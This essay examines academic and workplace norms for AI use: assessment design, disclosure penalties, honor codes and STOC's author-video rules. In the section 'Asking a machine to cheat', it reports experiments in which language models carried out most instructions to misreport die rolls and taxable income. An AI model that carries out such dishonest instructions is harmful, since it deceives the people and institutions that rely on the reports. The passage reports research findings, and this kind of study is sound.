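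Disabled students may lose more than other students when a university moves work from home into an exam room. A student who writes slowly can take an extra day at home without asking anyone, but in an exam she needs permission for extra time. An oral exam can put a student who stammers at a disadvantage regardless of what she knows. Some students use dictation or reading software that now contains generative AI, and a blind student may use camera glasses to read print. A university that bans these tools from exams has to provide a secure alternative, and each individual arrangement needs a room and a supervisor.

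Timed exams also measure a narrower set of skills. Gernsbacher, Soicher and Becker-Blease (2020), in *Four Empirically Based Reasons Not to Administer Time-Limited Tests*, argue that time limits make tests less valid, less reliable, less inclusive and less equitable. A test is valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. If two students understand the material equally well, a tight time limit gives the faster reader a higher mark. A generous limit would reduce this problem and the number of students who need special permission for extra time.

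Even a generous exam can't test whether a student can find sources, revise an argument over a month or debug a large program. Serrano liked take-home exams because professors could "challenge students a little more". He gave them up because he could no longer tell who had met the challenge. A take-home essay tests the more valuable skill only if the student does the work, so its advantage in validity shrinks as more students use a chatbot instead.

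### Sydney's two lanes

In 2025, the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into secure and open ones, an approach it calls "two lanes". Staff supervise secure assessments in person and decide whether students may use AI in them. In open assessments, students may use AI, and instructors can advise them how to use it well but can't forbid it. Danny Liu, who helped develop the approach, also co-wrote *Talk is cheap*, which criticizes unenforceable rules.

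Secure assessments are meant to show that graduates can do what their degree certifies. The University of Sydney plans them across a whole degree, so a student doesn't need a supervised exam for every skill in every course. Open assignments can then focus on learning and include tasks that wouldn't make sense in an exam room. Because these assignments don't ban AI, honest students no longer lose marks to classmates who use it secretly.

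MIT has left more to instructors than Sydney, where an instructor could prohibit AI only in a secure assessment. An MIT committee asked to identify innovations in assessment concluded that the faculty first had to address deeper questions about the structure and value of an MIT education. Its report, published in August (MIT, 2026), includes four sample syllabus policies, from unrestricted use of AI to a strict prohibition.

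Guy Curtis objects to a choice between banning AI and allowing any use, and his objection applies to Sydney's approach. First-year students may need to write essays without AI to learn to write, and they need far more practice than supervised sessions can provide. The Middlebury survey suggests that many would respect a request not to use AI, even if some wouldn't. Sydney's instructors can still advise students to write their own drafts and explain why, but students who take the advice may get lower marks than those who don't.

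Open assessments may also raise the stakes of the secure ones. Suppose each kind makes up half of a course grade. With AI, every student scores between 90 and 95 on the open work, while scores on the supervised exam run from 40 to 90. Two students' course grades can then differ by at most 2.5 points because of the open work, but by up to 25 because of the exam. Differences in grades would depend almost entirely on one exam, which is the kind of pressure Lang wanted to remove. An instructor can spread that pressure over several shorter supervised tests, but each needs a room, supervisors and separate arrangements for students who can't take it in the usual way.

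## Norms for AI assistance outside education

Universities set essays to build and test ability, while employers mostly pay for results, so a university's ban on AI text would make little sense in many offices. A student who hands in a chatbot's economics essay gets a grade for a skill she hasn't shown. If a bank later hires her to summarize economic reports, her manager may expect her to use the same chatbot, because the bank needs accurate summaries whether or not she learns from writing them.

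The value of some work outside education does depend on who did it. A recommendation letter is useful only if it gives the writer's own opinion of the candidate. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) writes that many letters for academic posts now seem to be AI-generated, which makes them harder to interpret. A law firm may also want a trainee to draft her first contracts without AI, for the same reason a law school would. The firm could borrow the task-by-task rules teachers use, but its managers would first have to decide what each task is for.

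Researchers disagree about the purpose of their work. A reader commenting on Bill Gasarch's blog post *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026) distinguished three views of mathematics: as a sport, where AI has no place; as human exploration, where people should guide it; and as a tool, where AI may do everything. Mathematicians with different views on this could disagree about whether someone who used AI to write a proof had done anything wrong.

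### College codes and employers' codes

Even if the rules differ, students might take habits of honesty from college to work. *The Influence of Collegiate and Corporate Codes of Conduct on Ethics-Related Behavior* (McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield, 1996) surveyed 318 people working in business who had graduated between 1962 and 1989 from two private liberal arts colleges, one with an honor code and one without. Those whose employer had a code of conduct reported less unethical behavior at work, especially if the employer implemented its code strongly. The effect of the college's honor code depended on how seriously the employer took its own rules.

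The study is weak evidence that honor codes have lasting effects. It included only one college of each kind, so nobody can separate the code's effect from that of the colleges' other differences. The graduates, some of whom had left college decades earlier, reported their own misconduct. People who have lived under a code may be less willing to admit breaking rules, as the online workers in Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' experiment were. Honest people may also choose employers with strong codes, just as honest students may choose colleges with them.

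*Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a study of 613 American management accountants, found a similar pattern at work. Accountants perceived less wrongdoing in organizations with a code, but were no more likely to report what they saw. Codes issued by the accounting profession affected neither perceived wrongdoing nor reporting. An employer that wants staff to report each other's secret AI use should expect a written code to help about as much as Princeton's duty to report did.

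### Asking a machine to cheat

Adults can now also be dishonest by having AI do it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, most of them using a die-roll game. Participants saw a roll and reported it, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. Behavior in this game predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, which is some evidence that dishonesty in one setting goes with dishonesty in others.

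In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or have a simple program report for them. Of those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. A second group told the program which number to report for each roll, and about 75% gave honest instructions. A third group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and about 50% chose the honest set. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as in the first experiment.

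In the deterrence model, delegation lowers the moral cost (m). A participant who turns a dial toward profit leaves the details to the program instead of lying directly by reporting a six after seeing a two. The students who felt that a chatbot's essay was theirs because they had written the prompts similarly avoided thinking of themselves as cheaters.

The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. Participants may also have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. But the pattern held when Köbis and colleagues relabeled the dial, and again when they measured how far reports exceeded the real rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The stakes in the experiment were tiny, whereas an employee who asks an AI system to "make the quarterly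 figures look good" has far more to gain and to lose.

People who write instructions in ordinary language don't seem to ask machines to cheat much more than they ask other people to. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for people. In a later experiment, participants reported income that was subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. On average, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of it and people to declare 85.0%.

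The four language models were far more likely than human assistants to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. The human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness was less effective than a specific ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the participant's message. An employer can't write a specific ban for every possible lie, but it can hold the person who gave the instruction responsible for the result. If the employer records what staff type, this is easier with a machine than with a human assistant.

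### What it costs to admit using AI

Colleagues may think less of workers who use AI, even for honest purposes. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested this in four experiments with 4,439 people. Dolan (2025) describes the designs in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 participants imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone they had used the tool.

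The second experiment suggests that they were right to worry. The researchers asked 1,215 people to rate fictional employees who had received help from AI, the same help from a coworker, or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the other groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

The penalty may depend on who is judging and on the task. In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and earned more if they chose a candidate who did well. Those who didn't use AI preferred candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often tended to prefer daily users. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as writing personalized emails. Participants in the last three experiments judged strangers from a short description, so the penalty may not apply when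 a manager has seen someone work hard for years.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked its output, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell even among people who used AI often.

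The two sets of experiments tested different things, so both could be right even though they seem to disagree about whether familiarity with AI removes the penalty. A manager who uses AI every day may expect another daily user to do a job well, and still trust a designer less for admitting that AI helped with a logo the manager paid for.

Other studies find a penalty in settings that matter more than a survey task. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers rate identical computer code and told some of them that an engineer had written it with AI. These reviewers rated the engineer 9% less competent, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such difference, so it is unclear whether disclosure rules would affect some groups more than others. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use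 penalties in primary care* (2026) reports that 1,030 people who saw advertisements for fictional family doctors rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with doctors who used it.

The penalty in that study was larger among younger participants, so it may not disappear as they replace older people. But the study compared doctors who said they used AI with doctors who said they never did, whereas most advertisements don't mention AI, and patients may soon assume that any doctor uses it. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people stigmatize colleagues who work with AI and help them less.

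The penalty seems smallest for technical work. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people judged AI use harshly for social tasks, where it suggested that the person cared less, and far more mildly for writing code or organizing schedules. Still, the engineers Acar and colleagues studied lost some standing for using AI on code.

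### Why disclosure rules erode

An employer that requires staff to disclose AI use is asking them to accept this penalty voluntarily. The deterrence model can describe their choice with a few changes. A worker who has used AI will hide it when

D > q × E + m

where D is what disclosing costs her, q is the chance that someone exposes her if she hides it, E is the cost of exposure, and m is her reluctance to deceive her colleagues. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else reduces trust even more than disclosure, so E is larger than D.

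Suppose disclosing her AI use would do an employee 20 units of harm, being exposed would do 30, and her reluctance to deceive adds 5 if she hides it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected harm from hiding it is 0.1 × 30 + 5 = 8, so she hides it. She would disclose only if the chance of exposure were above 50%. Even if exposure did 100 units of harm, a 10% chance would bring the expected harm from hiding to only 15, which is still less than 20. Detectors are unreliable on edited text, so few employers can raise the chance of exposure very far, and the disclosure rule mainly penalizes people who are strongly reluctant to deceive.

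Making disclosure mandatory doesn't prevent the loss of trust. In the 2025 experiments, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved, according to a summary from the journal that published them (OBHDP, 2025). In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann warn that this loss of trust can "incentivize concealment" and penalize those who comply. They analyzed written interviews, then ran an experiment with fictional cases and a replication. Participants who learned that a worker had used AI trusted the worker less. They also saw the work as less typical of how people do such jobs, the worker as less committed, and the result as less authentic.

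If workers who disclose AI use are penalized partly because it seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as more people disclose. Suppose it is 20 when hardly anyone discloses and 5 when nearly everyone does. The worker in the example, who loses 8 by hiding her AI use, would hide it in the first workplace and disclose it in the second, under the same written rule. An employer might therefore do better to start by having managers disclose their own routine use than by giving everyone a form. Nobody seems to have tested this in a real workplace, and more disclosure may not reduce doubts about workers' commitment or authenticity. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

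Disclosure rules can fail in practice, as one did at the 2027 edition of SODA, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who reviewed papers for the conference, calls the rule "effectively useless" in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) because it was vague and the conference rarely disciplined anyone who broke it. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from authors who admitted that they had never read it and had submitted it to see whether an AI-generated paper could get past the referees. Few authors who honestly disclosed their AI use gave enough detail to be useful.

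Kretschmer still wants journals and conferences to require disclosure, but in much more detail. His essay names the model he used and lists what he used it for, such as finding examples and recalling words. A referee could use a disclosure like that to decide which parts of a paper to check first. If authors had disclosed that AI wrote the proofs in the later pages, the experts might have read them.

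Gasarch doubts that disclosures of AI use are useful. If a conference promises not to hold AI use against authors, as he understands one conference does, they have no reason to lie, but he can't see what reviewers should do with the answer. Fortnow expects that once departments use disclosures to judge job candidates, people will word them carefully or misleadingly. Readers can still penalize authors when the conference doesn't. One commenter on Gasarch's post mostly skips papers whose authors say only that they have verified the proofs and take full responsibility.

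### STOC's test of understanding

The conference Gasarch was writing about, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), is one of the most important in theoretical computer science. STOC 2027 allows authors to use AI and asks them to show that they understand the result. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. People who wrote papers this way couldn't answer basic questions at a conference where people come to learn from each other. So a STOC talk, like a student essay, is partly meant to show what a person knows.

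Under the STOC call for papers, authors must disclose substantive AI use but not minor copy-editing. In a later explanation, the committee suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI, even if only to say that the authors used none. Reviewers may also use AI and must say how. Each author can appear on at most five submissions. The organizers post submissions publicly with the authors' names, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers put a paper into a chatbot without breaching confidentiality.

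Authors also had to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes by November 16, 2026. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should explain the main ideas of the proofs, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. At least one author must present and appear on screen. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. The conference won't publish the video.

This requirement makes papers harder to mass-produce. Someone who generated a hundred papers could submit only five under their own name and would have to record at least 100 minutes of explanation. A reviewer who suspects that nobody understood a paper can watch the author try to explain it, which is better evidence than a detector's score.

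The video can't show who had the ideas, whether the proof is correct, or whether the disclosure is true. One author can present for a group, so the others may understand very little. Nobody can interrupt a recording with a question, as an examiner can in an oral exam, and an author could rehearse a script about a proof she can't follow. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that reviewers could probably spot an AI-written script and that faking the whole video would for now cost too much. An author who studies an AI-generated proof until she can explain it passes the test, as the rules intend.

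Authors who frankly disclose AI use at STOC may still attract closer scrutiny than those who say nothing. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and the committee expects the videos to be most useful where someone suspects that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand. The committee could reduce this difference in scrutiny by having reviewers watch a random sample of videos, whatever the authors disclosed.

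The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice the number in each of the previous two years. Watching each paper's video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. Sophie Huiberts writes in *The STOC Video* (2026) that she spends about half a week on a polished video of her work. STOC doesn't ask for polish and says it will ignore production quality, but it lets reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Fortnow worries that this will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers and may strengthen unconscious biases, which is a greater risk now that reviewers see authors' names and faces.

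The other rules also have drawbacks. The limit of five papers could hurt students whose advisor has many projects, because the advisor must choose which ones to submit. Public posting may lead some authors to hold back early results that others could build on, or to use AI to extend those results quickly before anyone else does. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, chose a looser limit of 20 papers per author but allows only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. That rule targets unfamiliar authors directly, and it also prevents a newcomer with two good papers from submitting both.

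It is too early to say whether the STOC rules work. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new policies. The final number exceeded its forecast despite the limit, though it might have been even higher without it. The committee calls the rules experiments, but they apply to every author, so there is no comparison group. It will tell authors its decisions on February 1, 2027, and could then check whether those with weak videos had also written weak papers.

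A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar test for hiring. Fortnow quotes their advice that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and any number of earlier ones, and examine more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. One way is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and the audience can ask questions. A department needs to spend time on these talks only for the few people it might hire.
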